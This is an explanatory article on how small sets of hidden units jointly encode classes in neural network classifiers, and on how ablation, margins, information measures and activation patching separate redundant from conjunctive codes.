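# Conjunctive encoding by small sets of hidden units in image classifiers

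## How several hidden units can encode one class together

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the label. The elements that compute these numbers are called hidden units. A class may be encoded by the joint state of several hidden units, each of which is also active for other classes and can't identify the class alone. Trained networks often lack a separate unit for each class, so researchers can't always study how a network recognises a 9 by finding a unit that is active only for 9s.

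### Units, weights and scores

The standard teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits, and 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, describes a small one in full. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image. These feed a layer of 16 hidden units, which feeds a second layer of 16, which feeds ten output units, one per digit. For a given image, each hidden unit has a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Older networks used the sigmoid, which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Newer ones tend to use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which changes negative totals to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear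 function, each output would be just a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

Even this toy network has 13,002 weights and biases. Training adjusts them in small steps over many labelled examples until the correct output unit usually has the highest value.

In the convolutional networks commonly used for photographs, a "hidden unit" usually means a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image to produce a map of responses. At the end, the network often averages each map to a single number. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, ends with 2,048 such numbers.

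Whatever the architecture, the last step is usually the same. Call the activations in the last hidden layer h_1, h_2 and so on. Each class *a* has its own weight w_ai on every unit *i* and its own bias b_a, and its score is

s_a = Σ w_ai h_i + b_a, summed over the units *i*.

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. (Much of the literature calls these scores logits.)

An experimenter can test whether the network depends on a unit by ablating it (disabling it, usually by fixing its output at zero) and running the test images again. If the network classified 97% of the 9s correctly before the ablation and 60% afterwards, the class accuracy drop for 9 is 37 percentage points. If the unit's activation is normally around 5, some of that drop may occur because zero is an unusual value for the unit.

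### Why shared evidence cancels

A score on its own says little, since only the comparison with other scores matters. The margin between classes *a* and *b* is the score of one minus the score of the other, and subtracting the two formulas term by term gives

s_a − s_b = Σ (w_ai − w_bi) h_i + (b_a − b_b).

Each term in the sum is one unit's contribution to the margin, equal to its activation times the difference between its weights for the two classes. Suppose a unit responds to floppy ears, has an activation of 6 on some photograph, and has a weight of 1.5 for both "beagle" and "English foxhound". It adds 9 to each score and nothing to the margin, so ablating it lowers both scores without changing the choice between the two hounds. The same unit may account for most of the margin between beagle and tabby cat. A unit's importance for a class therefore depends on the rival class. When two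 classes are similar, most of the terms are close to zero, and the margin depends mainly on the few units whose weights differ.

(The arithmetic is exact for the last hidden layer only. Ablating a unit further back also changes the activations of the units it feeds.)

In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) built a classifier in which features shared by two classes cancel completely in the margin between them. Its last layer has no biases and its weights are all 0 or 1, so each class score is the sum of a few features, typically five. For a dataset of 200 bird species, they started from a ResNet-50 and kept 50 of its 2,048 final features. An optimisation procedure chose which features to keep and which five to assign to each class. It favoured features that correlate with their classes, penalised near-duplicates, and prevented any two classes from having the same five. The researchers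 then froze the assignment and trained the network further so that each feature could adapt to the classes sharing it. In their showcase example, the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ only in their head feature, so the margin between them is one head feature minus the other. *MonoQPM* (2026) starts from the same design, again with 0-or-1 weights, at most about five features per class, and fewer features than classes.

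QPM's designers forced it to work this way. In an ordinary network the weights can take any value, so one would expect the cancellation to be partial. Visser, Roberts and Hammer found this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (*Contrastive Concept Importance*, 2026). For each class, they broke the last layer's activations down into ten "concepts", each a fixed mixture of units, and computed how much every concept contributed to the margin between two classes. Several concepts that strongly raised the beagle score also raised the score for the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, so much of the general hound-like evidence cancelled. More of the same concepts raised the beagle score but had little effect on the score for the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often. One concept that ranked high for beagles overall mattered much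 less in the contrast with foxhounds, and another that could naively be read as evidence for "beagle" favoured the foxhound.

Visser and colleagues also checked the rankings by intervention. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts that contributed most to the margin shifted it more than removing two at random. They acknowledge that the breakdown into concepts loses part of the original activation, so the sizes of the contributions are somewhat uncertain. The direction of the effects was the same with or without that loss.

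### Local, conjunctive and distributed codes

A class may differ from its rivals in one hidden unit or in many. In a local code, a single unit signals a class or feature. In a conjunctive code, several particular units signal a class only when each is in the right state, which for some may be "off". In a distributed code, each class involves many units and each unit takes part in many classes.

A code can be both conjunctive and distributed. In QPM, every class needs its own set of features, and every feature serves several classes. Fifty units used as a local code can represent only 50 classes, but there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features out of 50, far more than the number of bird species. The drawback is that an observer can't identify the class from any single feature. Class selectivity, which measures how strongly one unit prefers one class, can therefore be low for every unit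 even when the code works well.

Several units can take part in encoding a class without all of them being needed. Two units may be copies of each other, so the network can lose either one. Or a class may depend on thirty units that each add a little evidence, none of which is indispensable.

### An invented example: the loop and the stem

3Blue1Brown introduces hidden layers with the hope that one unit might respond to a loop in the upper part of the image and another to a long line. As a made-up example, suppose a digit classifier had two such units. Unit *u* is 1 when there is a small closed loop in the upper half of the image and 0 otherwise. Unit *v* is 1 when there is a vertical stem and 0 otherwise. The score for "9" is 2u + 2v − 3, and for now a positive score means "this is a 9".

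| Digits | Loop *u* | Stem *v* | Score for "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The 9 shares its loop with the 8 and its stem with the 1, the 4 and the 7. Only the 9 has both, so only it gets a positive score. A 4 drawn with a closed top would also switch on *u*, and the network would misclassify it as a 9, as people sometimes do.

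Ablating *u* lowers the score of every 9 from +1 to −1, the score a 4 gets, so the network recognises no 9s. Ablating *v* instead also lowers every 9 to −1, this time the score of an 8, and the network again recognises none. Ablating both lowers the score to −3, but accuracy can't fall any further. Accuracy on 9s therefore drops by 100 points in all three experiments, and the pairwise excess (the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops) is −100. The excess is negative even though the units work together, because both are necessary and so removing either one already causes the full drop.

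A real classifier has no fixed threshold at zero, only rival scores, so let the score for "4" be 2v − 2u − 1 and the score for "8" be 2u − 2v − 1. Each digit now wins on its own images by a margin of 2. The margin of 9 over 4 is

(2u + 2v − 3) − (2v − 2u − 1) = 4u − 2,

and the stem has vanished from it, because both classes weight the stem equally. The margin of 9 over 8 is 4v − 2, with no loop in it. Against any one of these rivals, then, a single unit decides. The code for 9 is conjunctive because the 9 has to beat both of them, and it needs a different unit for each. Ablation now produces specific errors as well: without *u* the network reads 9s as 4s, and without *v* it reads them as 8s. Removing *u* also harms the 8s, which used the loop, and leaves the 4s alone.

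With the weights fixed at 2 and 2, the constant determines whether both units are needed. If it rises from −3 to −1, either unit alone makes the score positive. If the two units are duplicate loop detectors, such a score indicates that the upper loop is present, and ablating either unit alone does no harm because the other keeps the score positive. Several units can also each add evidence for a class. Suppose five units are all on for a 9, each with weight 1, and the constant is −2.5. The score is 2.5 with all five, 1.5 with four and 0.5 with three, and it turns negative once any three are removed. In all these cases the score is a weighted sum, and whether a unit is necessary depends on how far the sum exceeds the threshold or the best rival class's score.

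Real digit networks need not contain such clear features. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines the small network after training, when it labels about 96% of new digits correctly, and finds that the hoped-for edges and parts did not appear. The weights leading into the first hidden layer look almost random, with some loose blobs, and the network confidently labels an image of pure noise as a 5. The loop and stem therefore illustrate a kind of code, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given network uses such a code, and over which features.

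### Where the idea comes from

The terms "local representation" and "distributed representation" go back to *Distributed Representations*, a book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986). A local representation uses one unit for each thing, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units for each thing, with each unit taking part in many patterns. One of the chapter's examples is a precursor to the cancelling of shared evidence. They argued that a network should represent all apes with the same pattern on one group of units and different patterns on another group, so that it can generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas. What it learns about apes in general can then be attached to the shared pattern, and what it learns about chimpanzees alone can be attached to the pattern specific to them.

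The 1986 chapter has a section on "conjunctive encoding", but uses the term differently, for a solution to the binding problem. Suppose one group of units records the horizontal position of a dot and another group records the vertical position. With two dots on the page, two units are active in each group, and nothing shows which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. Conjunctive encoding solves this by assigning a separate unit to every combination, which makes the code local. This takes many units, because with *k* dimensions, the accuracy with which they locate a point grows only as the *k*th root of their number.

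Coarse coding was an alternative that needed fewer units. Each unit has a large zone that overlaps with many others, and a point activates every unit whose zone contains it. A single active unit locates the point only roughly, but the overlap of all the active zones is small. For a feature with *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to the number of units times the zone radius to the power *k* − 1, so with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. This works only while the features present at one time are sparse. If many points fall in each zone, the pattern of activity no longer distinguishes them. Hinton and colleagues extended the idea from positions to discrete items, which gives the conjunctive code defined above. Each unit stands for a set of items, and a particular item is the intersection of the sets whose units are active. The loop unit stands for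 {8, 9} and the stem unit for {1, 4, 7, 9}, so the intersection is {9}.

Neuroscientists still use both senses. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* attributes the combinatorial explosion to the assumption that every conjunction needs a separate unit, and credits the 1986 chapter with the solution. George, Abraham and colleagues (2018), in *Random neuronal ensembles can inherently do context dependent coarse conjunctive encoding*, illustrate the compromise with coloured shapes. One of their schematic neurons responds to a red square, a blue square and a red circle, so its activity alone doesn't identify the object. A red square activates neurons 1 and 6, and a blue circle activates neurons 5 and 6, so each pair identifies an object that neuron 6 alone could not. They then stimulated cultured rat neurons with 56 patterns and found that single electrodes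 responded to many of the patterns, while simple linear readouts over 120 electrodes could separate them.

Weighted sums cannot capture every combination of units, as the 1986 chapter shows with spelling. In its example, strings start with *w* or *l* and continue with *i* or *e*, and *wig* and *leg* count as words while *weg* and *lig* do not. With one unit per letter, no set of weights can pick out the words. The totals for *w* plus *i* and *l* plus *e* would both have to be higher than the totals for *w* plus *e* and *l* plus *i*, but the two pairs of totals add up to the same number. Adding units for the letter pairs *wi* and *le* solves the problem. For the same reason, no margin between two classes can follow an either-but-not-both rule over two units in the last hidden layer. If a network needs such a rule there, an earlier layer has to compute it and pass it on as a separate unit.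 A weighted sum can handle a both-together rule like the one for 9 without this extra step.

Hinton and colleagues also ran what would now be called an ablation. They trained a network with 20 intermediate units to map 20 three-letter strings to arbitrary "meanings", and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable but eliminated none. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. Under a local code, removing a unit would have eliminated one word completely. A distributed code with some redundancy should produce this kind of mild, scattered damage, whereas the loop-and-stem network, which had no redundancy, lost the 9s completely.

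Six years later Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, looked for conjunctions in a network that nobody had designed to contain them. Their scenes had two locations, each either empty or holding one object in one of three shapes and three colours, which makes (3 × 3 + 1)² = 100 possible scenes. A network with 12 inputs, 20 hidden units and 12 outputs learned to reproduce each scene at its output. Wiles and Ollila treated the 20 hidden activations for each scene as a point in a 20-dimensional space, and used a statistical method that finds the directions along which chosen groups of points lie furthest apart. All scenes containing something red fell in one region, and all scenes containing something blue fell in another. The scenes with one red and one blue object lay where the two regions overlapped. Grouping the same points by shape gave another set of overlapping regions.

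The network also separated scenes with zero, one and two objects, although its task did not require this. A smaller version with 8 hidden units did not, and Wiles and Ollila attributed the difference to the larger network's spare capacity. They chose the groups before looking for directions that separate them, so the result shows that the conjunctions could be read from the layer as a whole, but not which units carried them or whether the output depended on them.

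### Redundancy and synergy in bits

Information theory gives a precise way to distinguish cases where either unit is enough from cases where both are needed. The uncertainty about a target is called its entropy. For a yes-or-no target that is "yes" with probability *p*, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The mutual information between a unit and the target is how much reading the unit reduces that uncertainty on average. One can also compute mutual information for two units read together.

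Three examples each have one target and two units, with each unit on half the time. In the first, the units always agree, and the target copies their shared value. In the other two, the units are independent. The AND target is on only when both units are on, and the XOR target is on when exactly one is.

| Target | From unit 1 alone | From unit 2 alone | From both | Both minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
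| Copy of a shared bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND row, the target is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. When unit 1 is off, the target is always off, which leaves no uncertainty. When unit 1 is on, the target is equally likely to be on or off, so 1 bit remains. Unit 1 is on half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and unit 1 provides 0.311 bits of information about the target. Reading both units removes all the uncertainty.

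Redundancy is information about the target that either unit supplies on its own, and synergy is information that only the two together supply. Hardly anyone disputes that the copied bit is pure redundancy and XOR is pure synergy. For the general case, partial information decomposition splits the total into four parts: redundancy, what is unique to unit 1, what is unique to unit 2, and synergy. A single unit supplies the redundancy plus its own unique part, and both together supply all four. The last column of the table therefore equals synergy minus redundancy, which can mislead. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example in which the target consists of a shared bit and an XOR bit side by side, so the difference is zero even though there is a full bit of redundancy and a full bit of synergy.

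The scheme has four unknowns and only three measurable quantities, so researchers have to define one of the parts, and their definitions give different results for AND. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem (2011)* took the view that independent units cannot provide overlapping information, which makes the redundancy zero and the synergy 0.189 bits. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, applied the measure that came with the original decomposition and got 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information (2012)* explains well how independent units can be redundant. If either unit is off, the target must be off, so both units can provide the same information, and this overlap comes from the rule and not from any correlation between the units. Griffith and Koch also argued for some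 redundancy. They used two earlier measures to place the synergy above 0.189 bits and no higher than 0.5, then tightened those bounds with their own measure.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies a newer measure of synergy to the same gate. It measures how much one could reveal about the target without revealing the state of either unit. The most informative option is to reveal only whether the two units agree. If they differ, the target must be off, and if they agree, the target is equally likely to be on or off, which gives 0.311 bits. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no single measure is best for every purpose. Any figure for the synergy between two units should therefore be reported with the measure used, whereas the first three columns of the table hold under any of the measures.

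The loop-and-stem code is an AND, but the AND row does not apply to it directly because the digits do not turn each unit on half the time. If all ten digits are equally common, the loop is present in two cases out of ten and the stem in four. There are then 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a digit is a 9. The loop unit alone provides 0.269 bits of information, nearly twice the stem unit's 0.144, and together they provide all 0.469. Yet the two units were equally important in the ablations, where removing either made the network miss every 9. The two measures need not rank units alike, because information measures what an observer could learn from a unit, while ablation tests what the network's output depends on. Riedl and Rosas argue more generally that synergy in observed activity does not establish that the system uses it, and they recommend ablation or another intervention to find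 out.

Redundant information survives the loss of a unit because another unit also carries it, while synergistic information can disappear with a single unit if nothing else in the layer duplicates that unit. Griffith and Koch show that adding an exact copy of one XOR input leaves the synergy unchanged at 1 bit, although the target no longer depends on the original input. Similarly, if the digit network had a second loop detector that took over when the first failed, ablating either one alone would have no effect, even though a 9 would still require both a loop and a stem. An experimenter who removed units one at a time would therefore miss the conjunction.

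Removing or reading larger groups of units is the obvious remedy, but the computation required grows quickly. The decomposition has 18 parts for three units, according to Timme and colleagues, and the full version is intractable for six or more. Studies of real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units, usually examine pairs or small subsets, or report only the balance of synergy over redundancy.

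## Removing one and two units from a digit classifier

The loop-and-stem example shows what ablation does to a network with hand-chosen units and weights. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran the same kind of experiment on a trained network. They removed hidden units one at a time and in pairs, and checked which digits the network could still classify.

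The network classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It is about the size of 3Blue1Brown's, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units. After 100 passes over 60,000 training images, it labelled 94.64% of 10,000 new images correctly. Accuracy by digit ranged from 91.4% for 8s to 98.4% for 1s.

The researchers ablated units in the first hidden layer, which reads the pixels directly. To ablate a unit, they set all its incoming weights to zero. Because the network had no biases, the unit then output zero for every image, which is equivalent to deleting it.

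### One unit at a time

| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on single classes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80; 6 and 8 lose around 30; the rest lose less than 10 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

The four digits that depend most on unit 12 are the same four that share a vertical stem in the invented example. Meyes and colleagues did not establish what unit 12 responds to, so the match may be a coincidence. But if recognizing both 4s and 9s depends on the unit, it is unlikely to distinguish between them, and other units have to do that.

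The researchers also placed all the test images on a two-dimensional map that puts similar images close together. Most of the digits misclassified after removing unit 12 lay in one region of the map that spans several classes, which suggests a feature those classes share. The digits misclassified after removing unit 20 formed small clusters within their classes, as one would expect if the unit mattered for certain ways of writing a 1, a 6 or a 9.

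Removing unit 19 mostly harmed a single class, which makes it the easiest unit to interpret, but removing unit 12 reduced accuracy four times as much. Units 6, 11, 13 and 18 hardly mattered, and their incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks from different starting weights and again found, across all 400 first-layer units, that removing a unit tended to reduce accuracy more if its weights had changed more in training. The way different classes depended on particular units was less consistent. On average, recognising 1s and 4s depended on a few particular units more than recognising 2s did, but individual networks departed from this pattern.

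### Two units at a time

Meyes and colleagues looked among the 190 possible pairs of the twenty units for pairs with a positive pairwise excess, meaning that removing both units together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Units 4 and 16 had the largest excess.

The clearest class-specific case is units 12 and 19. The network classified more than half of the 6s correctly with either unit removed, but misclassified them with both removed. For units 5 and 10, the digits misclassified only when both units were removed included 1s and 3s that lay close together on the map. Removing both units also raised accuracy on 5s by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 for removing unit 5 alone and 0.45 for removing unit 10 alone. The test set contains 892 fives, so these gains amount to 46, 28 and 4 digits.

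Meyes and colleagues concluded that such pairs are redundant. On their account, the network can still recognise a 6 without unit 12 because unit 19 represents the relevant features well enough, and vice versa. Amjad, Liu and Geiger repeated this interpretation in a later revision of *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018). They also observed that removing many units together often does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, and took this as a reason to study units in bulk.

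A digit that survives the removal of either unit alone but not of both adds one to the excess. A digit that fails in all three experiments subtracts one, because the sum of the single drops counts it twice. A digit that needs only one of the two units adds nothing. The excess for a class is the total of these contributions, so a value near zero could mean that many digits of the first two kinds cancel out. Removing unit 12 alone causes only about 30% of the 6s to be misclassified, so their excess is very probably positive.

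The accuracy a class has left also limits how large the excess can be. After the removal of unit 12, the 9s had less than 20 points left, while the 6s still had more than 60. The 6s may stand out in the joint removal partly because they had more accuracy left to lose, and not because units 12 and 19 have a special relationship to them.

A gain counts as a negative drop, so the pairwise excess for 5s is −1.57 points even though the joint effect is the larger one. Removing unit 3 raised accuracy on 5s but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. This looks more like a shift towards the answer "5" than better recognition, because class accuracy on 5s counts only real 5s, and a network that called every image a 5 would score 100% on them. Meyes and colleagues suggest instead that selective ablation might push a network beyond the accuracy it reached in training. The labels that the network gave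 to the other digits would show whether it had shifted towards "5".

### What a positive excess can mean

Suppose the correct digit's score beats the next highest by a margin of 3, and two units each contribute 2 to that margin. Removing one unit leaves a margin of 1, so the network still gets the digit right. Removing both leaves −1, and the network gets it wrong. If every image in the class behaved this way, accuracy would drop by 0 points when either unit was removed alone and by 100 when both were removed, for an excess of +100. Two copies of the same detector would give the same figures. But the units in this example could respond to different features, such as a loop and a stem, with neither taking over from the other. The network tolerates losing either one because the original margin was larger than that unit's contribution.

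If the margin is 1 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, removing either unit causes a misclassification, and the excess is −100. If the margin is 5, the classifier still gets the digit right after losing either unit or both, and the excess is 0. The classifier may therefore need both units to recognize a scrawled 9 but still recognize a neat 9 after losing either one.

The table compares these weighted sums with two arrangements in which a later layer combines the units. In the first, a later unit is active only if both earlier units are, and it contributes 4 to the margin. In the second, the later layer contributes 4 if at least one of the earlier units is active. The margin excess uses the usual formula with drops in the margin instead of accuracy.

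| Arrangement | Margin intact | Without one unit | Without both | Accuracy excess | Margin excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later unit needs both | 3 | −1 | −1 | −100 | −4 |
| Weighted sum, small margin | 1 | −1 | −3 | −100 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, larger margin | 3 | 1 | −1 | +100 | 0 |
| Perfect backups | 3 | 3 | −1 | +100 | +4 |

A negative accuracy excess is therefore good evidence that the network needs both units to classify many images correctly. A positive excess shows only that the network can classify many images correctly with either unit removed, but not with both removed. It doesn't show that the units carry the same information, so the conclusion Meyes and colleagues drew goes further than their measurement supports.

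Removing unit 12 or unit 19 can't change the other's activation, because both are in the same layer and take only the pixels as input. This rules out the kind of backup found in some networks, where a dormant component becomes active when another fails. If the two units back each other up, both must already have been active, and the second layer must have needed only one of them.

### Measurements that separate the cases

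The simplest remedy is to record margins as well as accuracy. If two units are perfect backups for each other, the margin changes only when both are removed, whereas if each adds evidence, removing either one lowers the margin by that unit's contribution. The rival class has to stay the same across these comparisons, because the strongest rival may change after an ablation. With ten digits, it is safest to record all nine margins, one for each incorrect digit.

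Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied the pairwise formula to margins in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 hidden units and overwrote them, in every possible combination, with their activations on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from additivity. Overwriting all 12 units changed the answer to 28 questions, and 17 of these had two disjoint subsets that each changed it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and of 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the contrast is exploratory, but it is what a weighted sum predicts, because several different removals can each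 change the answer when the margin is small.

Another approach is to restore activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish between copying activations from an altered input into a normal run, which tests whether they are necessary, and copying normal activations into the run on the altered input, which tests whether they are sufficient. With the digit network, one could present a 3, which has neither an upper loop nor a stem, and give one or both units the activations they have for a 9. If a later unit requires both, restoring only one has no effect. If the units are backups, restoring either one has the full effect, and restoring the other adds nothing. If they add evidence, restoring each one raises the margin by its own amount.

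Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. They ran one search for connections that matter when removed and another for connections that matter when restored. They labelled connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They then removed one or two connections leading to the same component. Removing a second AND connection added little damage, removing a single OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did far more damage than removing one. They measured damage as a shift in the model's output probabilities. If they had measured only accuracy, two ADDER connections would look like an OR when the model had a comfortable margin. Both searches also need to keep a similar number of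 connections, or some ADDER connections will be mislabelled.

One can also measure a unit's effect again after removing its suspected partner. For two units and a fixed margin, the growth in that effect equals the margin excess, (joint drop − drop from *u*) − drop from *v*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of growth to find dormant backups in GPT-2 small. When the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, three components do much of the computation, but removing them lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28 because eight others compensate. Removing all eleven lowers the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

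Gong and colleagues also proved that every measurement of one unit in the intact network can be the same for a perfectly dormant backup as for an irrelevant unit. The 1.4-point drop from removing unit 6 is therefore weak evidence that the unit is irrelevant to the digit network. Its weights are nearly untrained, which is better evidence that it is irrelevant.

### Groups of units in larger networks

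In the same 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters from VGG-19, a much larger convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They grouped filters with similar weights and removed between 1% and 25% of a layer at once. If similar filters are redundant, removing them together should cause damage that removing only one does not. Two of the deeper layers were far more sensitive than the others, while in one layer, removing a quarter of the filters did hardly more damage than removing a tenth. The researchers suggested that other filters duplicate the features in that layer, but the result could be the same if its filters contributed little to most margins.

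Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, looked for groups more directly. They trained one network design on three sets of small greyscale images with ten classes each, which were the MNIST digits (99.0% accuracy), cursive Japanese characters (95.3%) and items of clothing (91.2%). Each network had three convolutional layers and two further hidden layers, or 17,280 units counting each filter position separately. They recorded every unit's activation on 9,984 test images and mapped the units, placing those with similar responses close together.

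Different clusters of units were active together for different classes, and some regions of the map served several classes. In the clothing network, the units most active for trousers, the units most selective for trousers, and the units whose removal particularly reduced accuracy on trousers formed three different patterns. Neither strong activity nor selectivity was enough to identify the units that mattered, so a group of units that is active together is only a candidate for a joint code.

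These networks tolerated small ablations well, so the researchers removed a random half of the units in a layer and averaged the results over 100 draws. In the digit network, performance fell most on 7s and least on 3s. The researchers suggested that the network may use more of its capacity for 7s or may represent 3s more redundantly. Larger margins for the 3s could also explain the difference.

They also examined whether classes start to overlap inside a damaged network. Removing half the first-layer filters from the network for Japanese characters lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one class and by only 0.4 for another. For each layer, they mapped the test images and calculated how often an image's six nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. The ablation hardly changed this score in the intermediate layers. The score fell in the output layer, where the misclassified images, most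 of them from the worst-affected class, no longer formed separate clusters.

Meyes and colleagues inferred that the network had lost the subtler features that distinguish classes but still represented the strong ones, perhaps because it represented them redundantly. The neighbour score can't confirm this. If all the images of a class shift together towards another class, they remain each other's neighbours, so the score stays high until the two classes mix. Meyes and colleagues also point out that removing single units can't show whether a unit is important on its own or belongs to an important path through the network.

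### What to put in a removed unit's place

An ablated unit must still pass some value to the next layer, and the choice of value affects the result. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU unit that is often inactive, but not for one that is nearly always active. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues for using the unit's average activation, or its activation on another input. Both replacements remove the information that varies between inputs and keep what is constant.

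Yavuz gives an example from multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to zero lowered the margin by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions of the same kind had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on this constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular city.

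Zero can also carry information of its own. In the loop-and-stem network, setting the loop unit to zero on a 9 produces exactly the hidden state of a 4, so the network has false information that there is no loop, rather than just lacking information about it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of what the unit would have contributed. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. In GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value taken from another input. They argue that any damage above the minimum is due to spoofing.

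The evidence from image classifiers is less one-sided, and neither zero nor the mean is reliably the milder replacement for a unit's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed growing numbers of filters from convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs and found that zero did significantly less damage than the mean. Amjad and colleagues, who used fully connected networks, found that the mean did slightly less damage in a few cases.

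The pairwise excess also depends on the replacement values. In the loop-and-stem network, the excess for the 9s was −100 when both units were set to zero. Suppose the values come from a random image instead, with all ten digits equally common. Two images in ten have a loop, so a fifth of the 9s are still classified correctly when *u* is replaced, and accuracy drops by 80 points. Four in ten have a stem, so the drop for *v* is 60. If both values come from the same image, only another 9 has both features, and the drop is 90. The excess is therefore 90 − 80 − 60 = −50. Accuracy on the 4s, which did not fall when *u* was set to zero, now drops by 20 points because a fifth of them are given the *u* value of an image with a loop.

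In other cases the excess disappears. Suppose the two units that each contribute 2 to a margin of 3 would each contribute 1 at their average activations. Replacing both activations with their averages leaves a margin of 1, so no digit is lost and the excess falls from +100 to 0.

### States the network never met in training

A more basic objection is that ablation puts the network into states that no image produces, so its mistakes may reveal little about how it normally works. Using values from real images does not fully solve this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two activations whose natural combinations fill a circle of radius *r*. If the first activation comes from an image at the rightmost point of the circle and the second from an image at the top, each value is natural,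 but the combination lies √2*r* from the centre, outside the circle.

Such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, since the network may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether one can tell harmless departures from pernicious ones. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test sentence but could respond to interventions. Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor way to tell the two apart. On one task, the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other interventions were.

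Their own test, which forces later units back into their normal ranges and checks whether the answer changes, worked better. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, which is also the hardest case when studying joint codes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. That is reassuring about those models, but it is not direct evidence about image classifiers.

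The objection matters for pairs of units because removing two usually takes the network further from its normal states than removing either one. The damage caused by unfamiliarity can therefore be greater than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone, which would produce a positive excess even if the units were not redundant. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derived a related result for language models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The interaction between a replaced component and the rest of the network is zero if the later computation adds their effects. Otherwise, its possible size grows with the distance between the old and new activations. In the digit network, effects fail to add because an ablation switches some second-layer ReLU units on or off.

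Retraining the network after each removal avoids the unfamiliar states, but it measures what the network can learn to do without the unit. Gong and colleagues used a control that doesn't involve retraining. They removed other sets of three components that did about as much damage as the original three, and these removals did not expose the same backups. The equivalent control for units 12 and 19 would be to remove other pairs that reduce overall accuracy by about as much and check whether the network also fails to recognize half of the 6s.

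## A digit classifier built so that the right pairs of units are known

Meyes and colleagues inferred that units 12 and 19 of their digit network were redundant, but had no known answer to check this against. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) built a digit classifier in which two particular hidden units serve each digit, and used it to test a method for finding the units that carry information about a class.

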